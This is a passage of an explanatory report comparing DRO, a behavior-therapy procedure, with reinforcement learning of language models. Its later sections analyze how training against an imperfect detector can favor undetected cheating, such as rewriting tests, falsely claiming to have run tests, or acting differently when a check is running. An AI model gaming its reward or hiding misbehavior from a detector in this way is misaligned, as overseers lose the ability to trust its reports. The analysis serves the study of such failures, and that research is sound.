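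Harm might go unreported for other reasons. A therapist who sees screaming increase will probably change the plan within days, so the problem may be gone by the time anyone writes up the case. Successful treatments are also easier to publish than failed ones. But it is easy to blame the treatment for a rise in screaming that would have happened anyway, so a few anecdotes would not establish that the tokens caused it.

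The pooled data on 79 children with tics cover only the tics, so they can't be used to estimate how often DRO causes other problem behavior. If researchers had also watched for new problem behavior in these children and found none, they could have been fairly confident that DRO causes it in fewer than about 4 percent of similar children.

Researchers have already done this kind of search for side effects of extinction. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a response to criticism of applied behavior analysis, describes how Lerman and colleagues examined 41 data sets from people whose treatment for self-injury included extinction. A similar search for DRO would be useful, although it could include only cases in which someone had recorded other behavior as well as the target response. It would also need to separate people who were earning many reinforcers from those who were earning almost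 none, because a new problem would more strongly suggest accidental reinforcement in the first group and extinction in the second.

Even the best case studies reviewed here don't settle whether DRO accidentally reinforces other problem behavior. Vollmer's team found a new problem behavior and had good reason to attribute it to extinction, but mainly because their DRO schedules delivered so few reinforcers. Accidental reinforcement should be most likely when reinforcers are frequent and intervals are short, as in the tic studies, but those studies didn't count side effects.

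### What therapists can do about it

The most direct safeguard is to reward a specific behavior. A therapist can combine DRO with DRA, so that the boy earns one token for going 30 seconds without hitting and another for asking for attention. Some practical guides already include this in their description of DRO. In *Overview of Differential Reinforcement of Other Behaviors* (Bogin & Sullivan, 2009), the adult reinforces desired behaviors, so a screaming child would not get a token merely because he was not hitting.

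Therapists also need to choose the reward carefully, since something a child likes may set off the behavior they want to reduce. Brogan (2017), in *Differences in Immediate and Subsequent Effects of Stimuli on Vocal Stereotypy*, tested this with four children with disabilities who made repetitive sounds. In a short assessment, the researchers let each child use different items freely and observed the sounds. They found one well-liked item that went with few sounds and another that went with many. A therapist who considered only what the child liked best could easily have picked the second.

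The pigeons that kept pecking even when doing so lost them food had a similar problem, because the signal for food prompted the pecking. Piazza, Fisher and colleagues, in *A preliminary procedure for predicting the positive and negative effects*, adapted a preference test to predict how particular rewards would work in DRO for two people with severe self-injury. Therapists can run such a test before treatment begins, and it could cover other problem behavior as well. If a boy screams whenever someone takes a tablet computer away from him, a therapist can find that out before using it as a reward every 30 seconds.

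A third precaution is to withhold the token while the child is doing anything else seriously wrong. In the model of the boy who hits 40 percent of the time and screams 20 percent, screaming had a contingency strength of 0.5 because it guaranteed a token. If the therapist never gives a token during a scream, the boy has no chance of one while screaming and a 50 percent chance otherwise, so the contingency strength falls to −0.5.

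Withholding tokens for other problem behavior means the boy now earns them at 40 percent of the checks instead of 60 percent, which moves him closer to extinction. If a shortage of reinforcers made the woman in Vollmer's study aggressive, withholding more of them could produce the outbursts it was meant to discourage. It makes sense to withhold tokens for biting and spitting, but not for minor behavior like whining. A therapist could also wait until the screaming has stopped for a few seconds and then give the token, so that the boy loses fewer of them. But if she regularly calms him down first with extra attention, he may learn that screaming brings attention and then a token.

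Withholding tokens helps only with behaviors that the therapist has thought of and can see, and a child may also learn to perform the target response out of sight. The remaining safeguard is to record other behaviors as well as the target, which need not take much work. An aide could observe the boy for an hour a day, starting before treatment, and note what he is doing each time a clock beeps at 30-second intervals, using one letter each for hitting, screaming, playing and a few other activities.

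If the boy screamed for 20 percent of the time before treatment, the aide would mark about 24 screams in an hour. If hitting then fell to 5 percent of his time, the count would rise to about 38 just because other behavior, including screaming, filled the freed time. If the count stayed at 60, that would be a reason to change the treatment, however much hitting had fallen. To find out whether the tokens were causing the extra screaming, the therapist could briefly delay any token due during a scream, as in the test suggested for the computer experiments. If the count then fell back to 38, accidental reinforcement would be a plausible cause, although the boy might also have learned that screaming now delays his token.

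## When the target response is missed or hidden

A therapist gives the reward when she hasn't seen the target response, even if it occurred. If the boy hits his head while she is answering another child's question, the timer keeps running, and he gets a token for half a minute that included a hit. A child who hits himself only when nobody is in the room could earn every token without hitting himself any less.

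Researchers have studied this problem by running DRO on a computer programmed to break the DRO rule a set percentage of the time. In other studies, clinicians treat people who hurt themselves in private, and have to judge from wounds or occasional checks whether the behavior has stopped.

### Errors added on purpose

*Procedural fidelity* is the share of occasions on which someone carries out a procedure as designed. O'Neill and colleagues divide lapses into two kinds. In a *commission error*, the adult does something the plan rules out, such as rewarding the target response. An aide makes this error by rushing over when the boy hits himself. In an *omission error*, the adult leaves out something the plan requires, such as a reward the person has earned. This happens when the timer sounds after 30 seconds without a hit and nobody hands over the token.

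In 2023, Foreman and colleagues tested commission errors with six college students, who earned points by clicking moving circles. At first, a click earned a point if at least 3 seconds had passed since the last one. The rule then changed to DRO, and students earned a point for every 3 seconds without a click. The program alternated a minute of correct DRO with a minute in which it also rewarded some clicks. The share of clicks rewarded ranged from one in five (80 percent fidelity) to four in five (20 percent fidelity). Three students kept their clicking low even at 20 percent fidelity. For the other three, DRO stopped working at 60 percent fidelity or below.

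In 2025, Hronek and Kestner reported three experiments with six people each, at 100, 80 and 60 percent fidelity. According to O'Neill and colleagues, commission errors weakened the treatment for 8 of 12 people and omission errors for 2 of 6. Hronek, in *Evaluation of Commission and Omission Errors During Differential Reinforcement*, found that commission errors often raised clicking above its original rate. Omission errors raised clicking in some people, but it stayed below that rate.

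The points available help explain the difference. Before DRO began, a person could earn at most 20 points a minute, however fast they clicked, and waiting under correct DRO also earned 20. At 60 percent fidelity with commission errors, two clicks in five also earn a point. Someone clicking once a second would collect about 24 points a minute, and someone clicking twice as fast would collect about 48. People therefore have a reason to click faster than they did before DRO. With omission errors at the same fidelity, waiting earns only 12 points a minute, but clicking still earns nothing.

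The order of conditions mattered too. Commission errors did more harm to people who started at 60 percent fidelity and moved up to 100 than to people who started at 100 and moved down. A gradual decline from 100 to 80 to 60 also did less harm than a sudden drop to 60. With omission errors, the order made no apparent difference.

This makes sense if people have to click to find out that clicking earns points. Someone who has already learned to wait will rarely encounter a commission error, because the program makes one only after a click. This may be why three students kept waiting at 20 percent fidelity. They could have earned 48 points a minute instead of 20 by clicking once a second, but they probably didn't know that. If the same is true in clinics, accuracy matters most in the first days of treatment, before the child has learned that not hitting earns tokens.

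Experiments disagree about which kind of error is worse. O'Neill (2025), in *Effects of Treatment Integrity Level and Error Type on Dro Efficacy*, compared them directly and found omission errors slightly more harmful than commission errors, and a combination of both the most harmful. An older experiment on DRA, by St. Peter Pipkin and colleagues, is closer to Hronek and Kestner's result. They gave students one button that stood for the problem behavior and another for the wanted one. Omission errors alone never brought the problem behavior back, even at 20 percent fidelity, while commission errors brought it back at 40 percent and below. Commission errors look more dangerous overall, at least for a response that people can repeat quickly, but with samples of six, chance could easily have affected the results.

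### Both errors at once

A distracted parent is likely to make both kinds of error. O'Neill and colleagues therefore combined them in their 2026 experiment and analyzed data from 11 adults. For the first minute and a half of each test, people earned points by clicking. The 2-second DRO then ran for three and a half minutes. At 80 percent fidelity, the program rewarded about one click in five and skipped about one in five of the points that people had earned by waiting. At 60 percent, it made each error about two times in five, and so on down to 20 percent. Most people went through every level twice.

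The second and third columns of the table show what someone would earn on average under the rules if they never clicked and if they clicked once a second. The last two columns show what O'Neill and colleagues found.

| Fidelity | Points a minute for waiting | Points a minute for clicking once a second | Median change in clicking | Tests in which clicking fell by at least 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
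| 100% | 30 | 0 | −93.5% | 14 of 22 |
| 80% | 24 | 12 | −91.5% | 17 of 22 |
| 60% | 18 | 24 | −94% | 13 of 21 |
| 40% | 12 | 36 | −54.5% | 7 of 20 |
| 20% | 6 | 48 | −5.5% | 2 of 22 |

DRO worked about as well at 60 percent fidelity as at 100, was much weaker at 40 and had almost no effect at 20. Contingency strength, the chance of a point after a click minus the chance of a point after a 2-second pause, also changes sign between 60 and 40 percent. It is −1 at 100 percent fidelity, −0.6 at 80, −0.2 at 60, 0.2 at 40 and 0.6 at 20. Below 50 percent, a click is more likely to earn a point than a pause is.

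Contingency strength cannot explain why commission errors did more damage than omission errors in Hronek and Kestner's experiments. At 60 percent fidelity, it is −0.6 for either kind of error alone (0.4 − 1 for commission errors and 0 − 0.6 for omission errors). It does not account for how many times a person can click in the time one pause takes.

At 60 percent fidelity, steady clicking would have earned more points than waiting, yet the median person almost stopped clicking. O'Neill and colleagues always ran the 100 percent condition first in each session, so people had usually learned to wait before they encountered any errors. Waiting at 60 percent fidelity also earned 18 points a minute, more than the 15 they could have earned before DRO began, which gave them little reason to experiment.

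The size of that improvement may explain why DRO held up better despite errors here than in the two earlier studies. Foreman's and Hronek's participants earned no more by waiting under correct DRO than they had by clicking, whereas waiting doubled the most that O'Neill's participants could earn. O'Neill and colleagues point instead to the shorter interval, which made it easier for people to discover that pausing earned points.

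Individual results varied widely around the median. Four of the 11 people cut their clicking in almost every condition, and three of those four had stopped completely by the end of every DRO phase except one at 20 percent fidelity. Another four did well at 60 percent but not at 40 or 20. The remaining three, roughly a quarter of the group, were clicking at or above their original rate by the end of the 60 percent phases, so a therapist can't assume that 60 percent fidelity is enough for everyone.

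Some of this spread comes from how the program made its errors. One person clicked only once in a 40 percent phase, and that click earned nothing, so she met no commission errors. Another never paused for 2 seconds during a 40 percent phase, so never earned a point that the program could withhold. People who stopped early avoided the errors that would have tempted them to resume, while people who kept clicking met those errors constantly, so small differences at the start could grow into large ones.

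DRO succeeded in slightly fewer tests at 100 percent fidelity than at 80, probably because the 100 percent phase came first and its average includes the time people spent working out the rule. In the statistical comparisons, only 20 percent fidelity differed reliably from 100. With only 11 people in the study, this is poor evidence that 60 percent fidelity works as well as 100. The drop at 40 percent was large, even though it narrowly missed the study's strict statistical threshold.

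Errors could do more harm over months of treatment than in phases of three and a half minutes. A child who tries hitting once a week has many more chances to learn that hitting is sometimes rewarded than a student who has stopped clicking for three minutes. But a child who has earned tokens for months by not hitting might be unaffected by an error that would have disrupted his progress in the first week.

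O'Neill and colleagues know of no study that describes which errors people commonly make when they run DRO in practice. Even specialists can be inaccurate in some sessions. In *Examining the Effectiveness of a Variable Momentary Differential Reinforcement of Other Behavior*, Hamilton, Clay and Kahng (2020) scored therapists' accuracy with two boys at a university clinic. The averages were 97 and 91 percent, but the worst sessions scored 62 and 63 percent.

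Supervisors may have trouble spotting such sessions. In *Frequency of Implementation Errors Negatively Affects Accuracy of Fidelity Data*, Aguilar, Cooper and St. Peter (2023) had novice observers score videos of a DRO-based procedure run at 40, 80 or 100 percent fidelity. The observers were less accurate when errors were more frequent, so a clinic that relies on inexperienced observers will have the least accurate fidelity data for the sessions with the most errors.

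### Random errors and blind spots

In all of these experiments, the computer detected every click but applied the wrong consequence on a random share of occasions. A therapist who misses a hit makes a different mistake, because she applies the rule correctly to a wrong count. She then gives the boy a token at the end of an interval in which he hit himself. O'Neill and colleagues list this among the errors that researchers have yet to test.

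Suppose the therapist misses half of the boy's hits at random. If the boy goes 30 seconds without hitting, he is certain to get a token. His chance falls to 50 percent with one hit, 25 percent with two, and about 13 percent with three. The misses weaken the penalty for hitting, but every hit still lowers his chance of a token. Because the misses are random, no way of hitting is safer than any other, which suggests that all he can learn from the tokens is to hit less.

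Now suppose that she sees every hit to the head and misses every punch to the thigh under the table. She might still miss half of his hits overall, but whether a hit loses him the token now depends on where it lands. He could respond by hurting himself less, or by switching to punching his thigh under the table.

The laboratory experiments could not produce the second response, because every click had the same chance of earning a point by mistake. Students could click more or less often, but they could not click in a way that was more likely to be missed. The finding that DRO usually still works at 60 percent fidelity therefore applies to errors that are equally likely for every target response. It may not hold when a check, such as an aide's glance or an automatic filter on an AI model's output, catches one form of a behavior and misses another.

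An observer can also start missing more of the behavior without becoming less careful. If the boy hits himself 18 times an hour in the open and twice under the table, the therapist records 18 of the 20 hits, or 90 percent. If he later hits himself twice in the open and 18 times under the table, she records only two, or 10 percent. Her notes then show a fall of 89 percent, although he is hitting himself as often as before. A test of her accuracy at the start of treatment would have been reassuring, but its result would no longer hold.

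Behavior does not necessarily move into a blind spot. The boy would have to hit himself under the table at least occasionally and learn that he keeps his tokens when he does. The hidden hitting would also have to give him whatever he gets from hitting in view. If he hits for attention, a punch that nobody notices gives him little reason to continue. Hiding is a more serious concern when the behavior is automatically reinforced. A child who picks his skin because of how it feels gets the same sensation under a blanket and still keeps his token.

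### Looking for new wounds

Some people injure themselves only when they are alone. Behavior analysts call this *covert* self-injury, and ordinary DRO is almost useless against it. The behavior stops while a therapist is watching, so she rewards the person for a pause that she caused by being there.

Grace, Thompson and Fisher dealt with this in 1996 by having staff check the person's skin and making the reward depend on finding no new injuries. They also used new injuries to judge whether the treatment had worked.

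A wound is useful evidence because it outlasts the act. Someone can stop picking when he hears footsteps, but the sore will still be there. A check every few hours covers all the time since the last one, so nobody has to watch or film him in private. If he keeps injuring himself in the same way out of sight, the checks should find new wounds.

The method is weak because the reward depends on a product of the behavior instead of the behavior itself. A person can still earn the reward if he slaps himself without leaving a bruise, scratches a part of the body that staff do not examine, or presses on his eyes. He can also lose a reward he deserved because of a graze from a fall. Once he has made one new wound, he has lost the reward for that period, so the rule gives him no further reason to stop until after the next check, much as with a non-resetting timer.

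More careful scoring helps with part of this. The Self-Injury Trauma Scale, which Iwata and colleagues published in 1990, has an observer classify wounds by type and estimate their severity and how much tissue they affect. The researchers compared 50 pairs of independently completed forms to see whether observers agreed on the location, number and type of injuries. A scale like this can show that wounds are becoming smaller as well as rarer. But observers can agree about a wound without knowing what caused it, and they cannot score an act that left no mark.

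How much this matters depends on why staff chose the target. If the aim is to prevent infection and scarring, a person who changes from gouging his skin to rubbing it is much better off, and the reward has worked. The same reasoning would be dangerous for head-banging, because a blow can cause a concussion without breaking the skin. When Hamilton and colleagues treated a 5-year-old who banged his head, their criteria for stopping a session included dizziness, nausea and loss of balance as well as bleeding and bruises.

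### Checking at unpredictable moments

Momentary DRO can also address covert behavior, since nobody has to be present between checks. Toussaint and Tiger used it for covert skin picking in *Reducing Covert Self-Injurious Behavior Maintained by Automatic Reinforcement* (2012). They checked at varying times, and picking decreased without punishment or extinction. According to Hamilton and colleagues, picking fell to near zero while the average gap between checks grew to 5 minutes.

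Because the checks are unpredictable, their results also reflect what happens between them. Someone who picks 5 percent of the time will fail about one check in 20. He would still pass ten in a row 60 percent of the time, but 60 in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so it takes a long run of clean checks to give good evidence that he rarely picks.

That reasoning fails if the person can tell when a check is coming. If a squeaky door warns him, he can stop picking in time and pass every check, so his rewards depend on how well he listens. Passing checks is therefore weaker evidence than a count of the behavior. The near-zero result for skin picking was a rate of picking, which suggests that the researchers also measured it between checks.

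Hamilton and colleagues' study shows why such a measure is needed. They used varying momentary checks with two boys with autism. Charlie, aged 5, hit, bit and banged himself, which had got him toys in the past. Dennis, aged 4, yelled. The therapist wore a headset through which a colleague told her when to check, so that the boys could not anticipate the checks. Observers behind a one-way mirror counted every instance of the problem behavior.

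Dennis's yelling fell. Charlie's self-injury also dropped quickly at first, with momentary checks every 40 seconds on average, but it rose when the average gap grew to 60 seconds and stayed high after the gap went back to 40. The therapists then changed to a fixed whole-interval rule, which worked, and they lengthened the interval to 5 minutes over many sessions. When they returned to momentary checks to see whether these could maintain the improvement, his self-injury increased quickly. It fell to near zero again once they brought back the whole-interval rule.

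A child who bites himself three times a minute, for a second each time, is biting 5 percent of the time, so he would pass 95 percent of momentary checks. Under a whole-interval rule that requires 40 seconds without a bite, he would earn a reward only about 14 percent of the time if the bites came at random. Momentary checks suit skin picking better, because a bout can last for minutes.

The momentary rule counted only what Charlie was doing at the moment of a check, so most of his self-injury didn't lose him a reward. He had no need to hide it, and he may never have worked out how the rule operated. If the therapists had recorded only the results of their checks, they could have seen a high pass rate while he was still hurting himself. The same problem probably affects other momentary schedules. Hamilton and colleagues note that in the 1999 study by Lindberg and colleagues, one participant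 earned 58 percent of the available rewards under varying momentary checks and 37 percent under fixed whole intervals. Another earned 87 and 65 percent. Both schedules had reduced self-injury, so much of the increase in rewards came from the more lenient rule.

### Three outcomes behind a clean record

A run of passed checks can mean that the behavior has stopped, that it continues where the check does not reach, or that it has changed into a form the check does not count. The table shows what each kind of check would find.

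| What has happened | Skin check for new wounds | Unpredictable momentary check | Continuous count by unseen observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behavior has stopped | No new wounds | All passed | Zero |
| It continues unseen in the same form | New wounds | Some failed, unless the person is warned | Counted |
| It has changed to a form the check misses | No new wounds | All passed | Zero, unless observers also count the new form |

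Skin checks are good at detecting self-injury that happens when nobody is looking, so Grace and colleagues could be fairly confident that a fall in new wounds did not just mean the person was injuring himself unobserved. From wounds alone, they could not have told whether he had stopped or had changed to something that left no mark. They used new wounds both to decide whether he earned a reward and to measure whether the treatment worked, so an act that left no mark would not have affected either.

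The skin-picking study could also show whether a child had stopped picking or was only doing it unseen, if someone measured picking while the child believed they were alone. The rate of picking would not show whether the child had switched to pulling hair or biting the inside of a cheek. Picking presumably felt good or brought relief, so a substitute that felt similar is the first thing to look for.

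Hamilton and colleagues were better placed than most to detect a change from one form of self-injury to another, because their definition for Charlie covered hitting, biting and head-banging. The definition for Dennis was narrower. A yell was a sound with a clear beginning and end that was louder than normal conversation, and each new breath started a new yell. Dennis could have whined at conversational volume all session without adding to the count, and a long yell counted the same as a short one.

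The computer experiments provide no evidence about the second and third outcomes. The program recorded every click, and a click has only one form, so if the record showed that a student had stopped clicking, the student had stopped.

Notes on everything a person does, like the aide's notes on the boy, would reveal a change in the form of the behavior only if they covered times when the person believed he was alone. A clinic that rewards clean skin checks could occasionally take such notes, with proper consent. If he turned out to be slapping his legs through his trousers, staff would need another way to detect it.

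## The same rule applied to training a model

A developer who wants an AI model to stop misbehaving can use much the same rule as the therapist. The model answers many requests, and a *detector*, which could be a person, a program or another AI model, checks each answer. The answer earns a reward of 1 if the detector finds nothing wrong and 0 otherwise.

This comparison with DRO is this report's own. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a neuroscientist who has spent 20 years training rats and mice, compares animal training with model training but does not discuss DRO.

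### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. *Reinforcement learning* uses rewards to change the probabilities. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a common version into four steps. The software samples several answers to one request, gives each a reward, compares each reward with the group's average, and adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

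The model does not change if every answer in the group passes, because only differences from the average count. But a boy who earns every token still receives the tokens, and they may go on reinforcing what he does. The model also does not change if every answer fails, which is closer to the clinic, where a therapist who starts with too long an interval may never get to deliver a reward.

### An example with three behaviors

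The following example is the writer's own illustration. Suppose that a model given a programming task does one of three things. It does the work honestly (good behavior), cheats in a way the detector misses (missed misbehavior), or cheats in a way the detector catches (caught misbehavior). Each behavior has a score *z*, and a *softmax* formula turns the scores into shares of the model's answers:

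share of behavior *i* = *e*^(*z*ᵢ) / (sum of *e*^*z* over all three behaviors)

A standard method called *policy gradient* changes the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For a softmax, each score moves in proportion to this amount:

change in score = share × (reward − average reward)

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyzes training with the same rule. The table shows the rule applied to three cases, with the behaviors listed in the order good, missed, caught.

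| Shares | Rewards | Average reward | Good | Missed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.7 | +0.06 | +0.15 | −0.21 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 1.5, 0 | 0.9 | +0.06 | +0.12 | −0.18 |

The rule favors whatever unflagged behavior is already common. In the first case, good behavior and missed misbehavior earn the same reward, but the score for good behavior rises three times as much because it is three times as common. In the second case, missed misbehavior is more common, so its score rises more.

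Small differences build up over many updates. If the developer keeps making small updates until caught misbehavior falls to 1 percent of answers, the first model ends up with about 90 percent good behavior and 9 percent missed misbehavior, while the second ends up with those two figures reversed. The detector flags 1 percent of answers from either model, although total misbehavior has fallen from 40 to 10 percent in the first and risen from 80 to 91 percent in the second.

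Rad and colleagues find a similar result for the training method they studied. Among the kinds of answer that count as good, the one that is most common at the start eventually dominates. They also find that the method cannot create a kind of answer that the model never produces. DRO has the same limitation. Savage advises using DRO when the learner already has other appropriate behaviors, and that advice would suit model developers too.

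In the third case, missed misbehavior earns 1.5 because cheating also does better on the task. The score of missed misbehavior now rises twice as fast as that of good behavior, even though it starts out only a third as common. Once missed misbehavior is more than twice as common as caught misbehavior, the average reward exceeds 1. Honest work then earns less than average, and its score starts to fall even though the detector never flags it. Continued training leads to undetected cheating on every answer, because that gives the highest average reward.

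### What the calculation says about the dispute over DRO

When everything unflagged earns the same reward, an unflagged behavior's score changes by its contingency strength multiplied by *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the behavior's share and contingency strength is *t*/(1 − *s*), as in the momentary check. For missed misbehavior in the first case, the change is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.04. As with the boy's screaming, the advantage fades as the caught behavior disappears.

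In children, it is an open question whether a reward strengthens a behavior that merely coincides with it, but this calculation gives a clear answer for models. A single lucky reward makes everything in an answer more likely. But if a habit, such as ending with a joke, is equally common in flagged and unflagged answers, the increases and decreases cancel out on average. In the long run, only habits that are more common in answers that pass the check become more likely.

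The calculation also removes the distinction between rewarding other behavior and penalizing the target response. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the average update, because the average reward rises by that amount too. Giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure therefore has the same average effect as giving 0 for a pass and −1 for a failure, although a child could experience the two quite differently.

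In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) show that when a penalty lowers one token's score, the scores of the other possible tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. *ExPO* (2025) warns that penalties alone will therefore not work well unless the model already favors correct answers.

Training uses a limited number of samples, so rewards and penalties can have different effects in practice. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training only on penalties preserved more variety in the model's answers than training only on rewards.

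### Random misses and blind spots in a detector

In the first case, the detector misses half of the cheating, and it always misses the same kind. Suppose instead that it missed half of all cheating at random. Every kind would then earn 0.5 on average, and the score for cheating as a whole would change by 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.8), or −0.12. Random misses would slow the decline of cheating, but they would not protect one kind of it, as consistently missing that kind does.

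Rad and colleagues predict that random errors in the detector affect how fast the model improves but not where it ends up, as long as the detector rewards good answers more often than bad ones. If it rewards bad answers more often, training makes the model worse. When they trained models on programming problems and deliberately added errors to the rewards, training switched from improving the model to making it worse at about the predicted point. Like the computer studies of DRO, these runs tested only random errors.

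### Credit for everything in the episode

The three-behavior example treats each answer as one choice, but a real answer contains many. An AI agent that uses tools may take dozens of steps before it receives any reward. Researchers call the whole sequence an *episode*, and they call the problem of working out which steps contributed to the result *credit assignment*.

Simple methods give every step the same credit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so an update that favors the answer favors every token in it.

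*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes a setup for software tasks in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. If an agent makes one bad tool call on the third turn and fails, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake. Likewise, if the agent cheats on the third turn without being caught and then works honestly, the cheating gets as much credit as the honest work.

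DRO and model training are probably most alike in that a reward for an unflagged episode, like the boy's token, arrives whatever else the agent did. But behavior analysts expect a token to have the most effect on what the boy did just before it arrived, whereas equal credit gives the first step of an episode the same weight as the last.

Some training methods give some tokens more credit than others. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that PPO, a widely used algorithm, estimates credit for each token separately. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a method for finding the tokens that decided each reward. In writing database queries, about 80 percent of the measured relevance fell on 26 to 29 percent of the tokens. The neuroscientist's essay recommends something similar, based on the clickers dog trainers use to mark the exact moment of a good action.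 A human trainer could mark the point where a model's reasoning first went wrong instead of giving one verdict on the whole answer.

More precise credit assignment does not help much with misbehavior that the detector misses. If cheating made the tests pass, a method that accurately finds the cause of the reward will give the cheating more credit.

### When the task is rewarded too

A model that earned rewards only for unflagged answers could earn all of them with blank replies, just as the boy can earn a token while screaming. Developers therefore usually reward the model for doing the task as well, for example by running a programming test that a blank file would fail. This makes the arrangement more like DRO combined with DRA.

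*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the technology company Xiaomi, describes such a rule. Many of the model's training tasks involve repairing software, and a repair earns a reward if it passes the tests. The model could cheat by downloading a newer version of the software and copying the fix. An automatic grader examines the attempts and cuts an attempt's reward to zero if it confirms that the attempt relied on a leaked answer. A copied fix that the grader does not recognize keeps its reward.

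On hard tasks, this kind of rule can favor undetected cheating even when honest work is common. With the first set of shares, if honest repairs pass the tests 40 percent of the time and undetected cheating always passes, the average reward is 0.44. The score for good behavior falls by 0.024, the score for missed misbehavior rises by 0.112, and the score for caught misbehavior falls by 0.088. These figures are the writer's own, but they show why it matters to limit opportunities to cheat as well as to penalize detected cheating.

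Before training began, Xiaomi's developers removed files that could reveal solutions, restricted network access, and had a separate AI agent search for remaining ways to cheat until it could find none. The grader confirmed cheating in fewer than 2 percent of attempts throughout the final training run. The preparation is a good reason to think the true rate was also low, but the figure includes only cheating that the grader could confirm.

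The Xiaomi report also describes a token-by-token rule for errors such as invalid tool names. In a successful attempt, tokens with a detected error receive no credit, and the developers redistribute their credit among the other tokens. If a tenth of the tokens in successful attempts had detected errors, and all tokens would otherwise have had equal credit, the remaining tokens would each receive about 11 percent more, unless a cap applied. Tokens with undetected errors would also receive the increase.

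Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) come even closer to DRO in *MiRL* because they name the misbehavior in advance. They first look for errors that a model often makes, such as falsely claiming to have run tests, and then start training from the point just before the model made one of them. An attempt earns a reward only if it passes the tests and an AI judge confirms that the model avoided that error.

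Tian and colleagues added the judge because tests alone can reward bad habits. A model that claims success without checking still earns the reward if its first attempt happens to be right. But their judge reads only the next five steps, so the model would keep its reward if it made the same error on the sixth. Because the rule was strict, no attempt earned a reward in 42 percent of the groups, and the model learned nothing from them.

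### Holding the model near its starting behavior

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behavior. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the ideal result of training with this penalty:

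new share ∝ original share × *e*^(reward/*β*)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If two behaviors earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both original shares by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same. The next table shows the result for the model that starts with 60 percent good behavior, using a *β* of 0.5.

| Situation | Good | Missed | Caught |
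|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Equal rewards, no penalty, when caught misbehavior reaches 1% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Equal rewards, with penalty | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| Missed misbehavior earns 1.5, no penalty, long run | Near 0% | Near 100% | Near 0% |
| Missed misbehavior earns 1.5, with penalty | 51% | 46% | 2% |

If undetected cheating earns more reward than honest work, the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps cheating from completely replacing honest work. If the two earn the same reward, the penalty preserves cheating that the more common honest work would otherwise have replaced. So staying close to the original model is only as safe as that model's undetected behavior.

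Real training may not reach this ideal. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a reward of 1 or 0 does not distinguish among passing answers, so a model that repeats one earns as much as a model that produces many. Dymetman argues that the penalty should in theory preserve the original mix, but that weakening it to get more passing answers tends to concentrate a real model on a few of them. Zhu and colleagues add that developers who train models to reason often make the penalty very small or drop it entirely. No clinical procedure has an obvious equivalent to this penalty, because a therapist cannot use a formula to keep a child close to his earlier behavior.

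### Time, hunger and frustration

A DRO interval is timed, while a model's reward usually comes at the end of an episode. Rewarding a model this way is most like whole-interval DRO without resetting. If one detected act of cheating reduces the episode's reward to zero, further cheating in the same episode brings no additional penalty.

The update formula also has no counterpart to hunger or frustration. A pellet is a stronger reward for a hungry rat than for a full one, and one of the women in Vollmer's study became aggressive when DRO brought her little attention. Losing a reward changes a model's probabilities, but nothing in the formula suggests that it would cause an outburst.

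Extinction does not carry over well to training a model either. A boy's hitting should eventually decline once it no longer brings attention, even if nothing else is rewarded. But a model's misbehavior declines only when some other answer gets a higher reward. If a developer gives every answer a reward of zero, each reward equals the average and the model does not change.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) shows that reinforcement learning can represent an omission procedure. A simulated animal could press a lever or choose "leisure", and in the second phase of training only leisure earned a reward. This was enough to study whether a habit of pressing would persist, but the simulation cannot show which other behavior the reward strengthens, because everything except pressing counts as leisure.

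### Behaviors that are linked

The three-behavior example is simplified because it changes each behavior's score separately. A real language model uses the same *parameters* (internal numbers) to produce all of its answers, so an update based on one answer can change many others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measure how strongly two answers are linked in this way. If the link is positive, rewarding one answer also makes the other more likely, and penalizing one makes the other less likely. Pairs of correct solutions to math problems had much stronger positive links when they used the same method than when they used different methods.

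Such links could make the simple calculation wrong in either direction. Suppose a model sometimes deletes a failing test, which the detector catches, and sometimes rewrites the test so that it always passes, which the detector misses. If the two behaviors are positively linked, penalizing deletion will also discourage rewriting, which could decline even though the detector never catches it. But each reward for an undetected rewrite would also make deletion more likely, and could encourage cheating on tasks outside the training.

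Children generalize too. A boy who learns not to hit his head may also stop hitting his legs, or he may stop hitting his head only when the therapist is in the room. The neuroscientist's essay describes animals that generalize too broadly or too narrowly. A bird that gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly may avoid all insects, while a dog that has learned to sit in a training class may not sit at home. The essay recommends varying the irrelevant details during training so that the animal learns which details matter. For a model, one irrelevant detail to vary could be any sign that the detector is running.

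## Experiments on language models rewarded for harmless or unflagged output

The three-behavior calculation predicts that a model trained to avoid detected misbehavior will do more of any unflagged behavior that is already common or earns extra reward. Several groups have trained real models in ways that test parts of this prediction, but almost none rewarded only the absence of detected misbehavior. Most also rewarded something else, such as a helpful reply or a correct answer, so their results apply more to how developers train models in practice than to pure DRO.

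### Evasive answers in place of harmful ones

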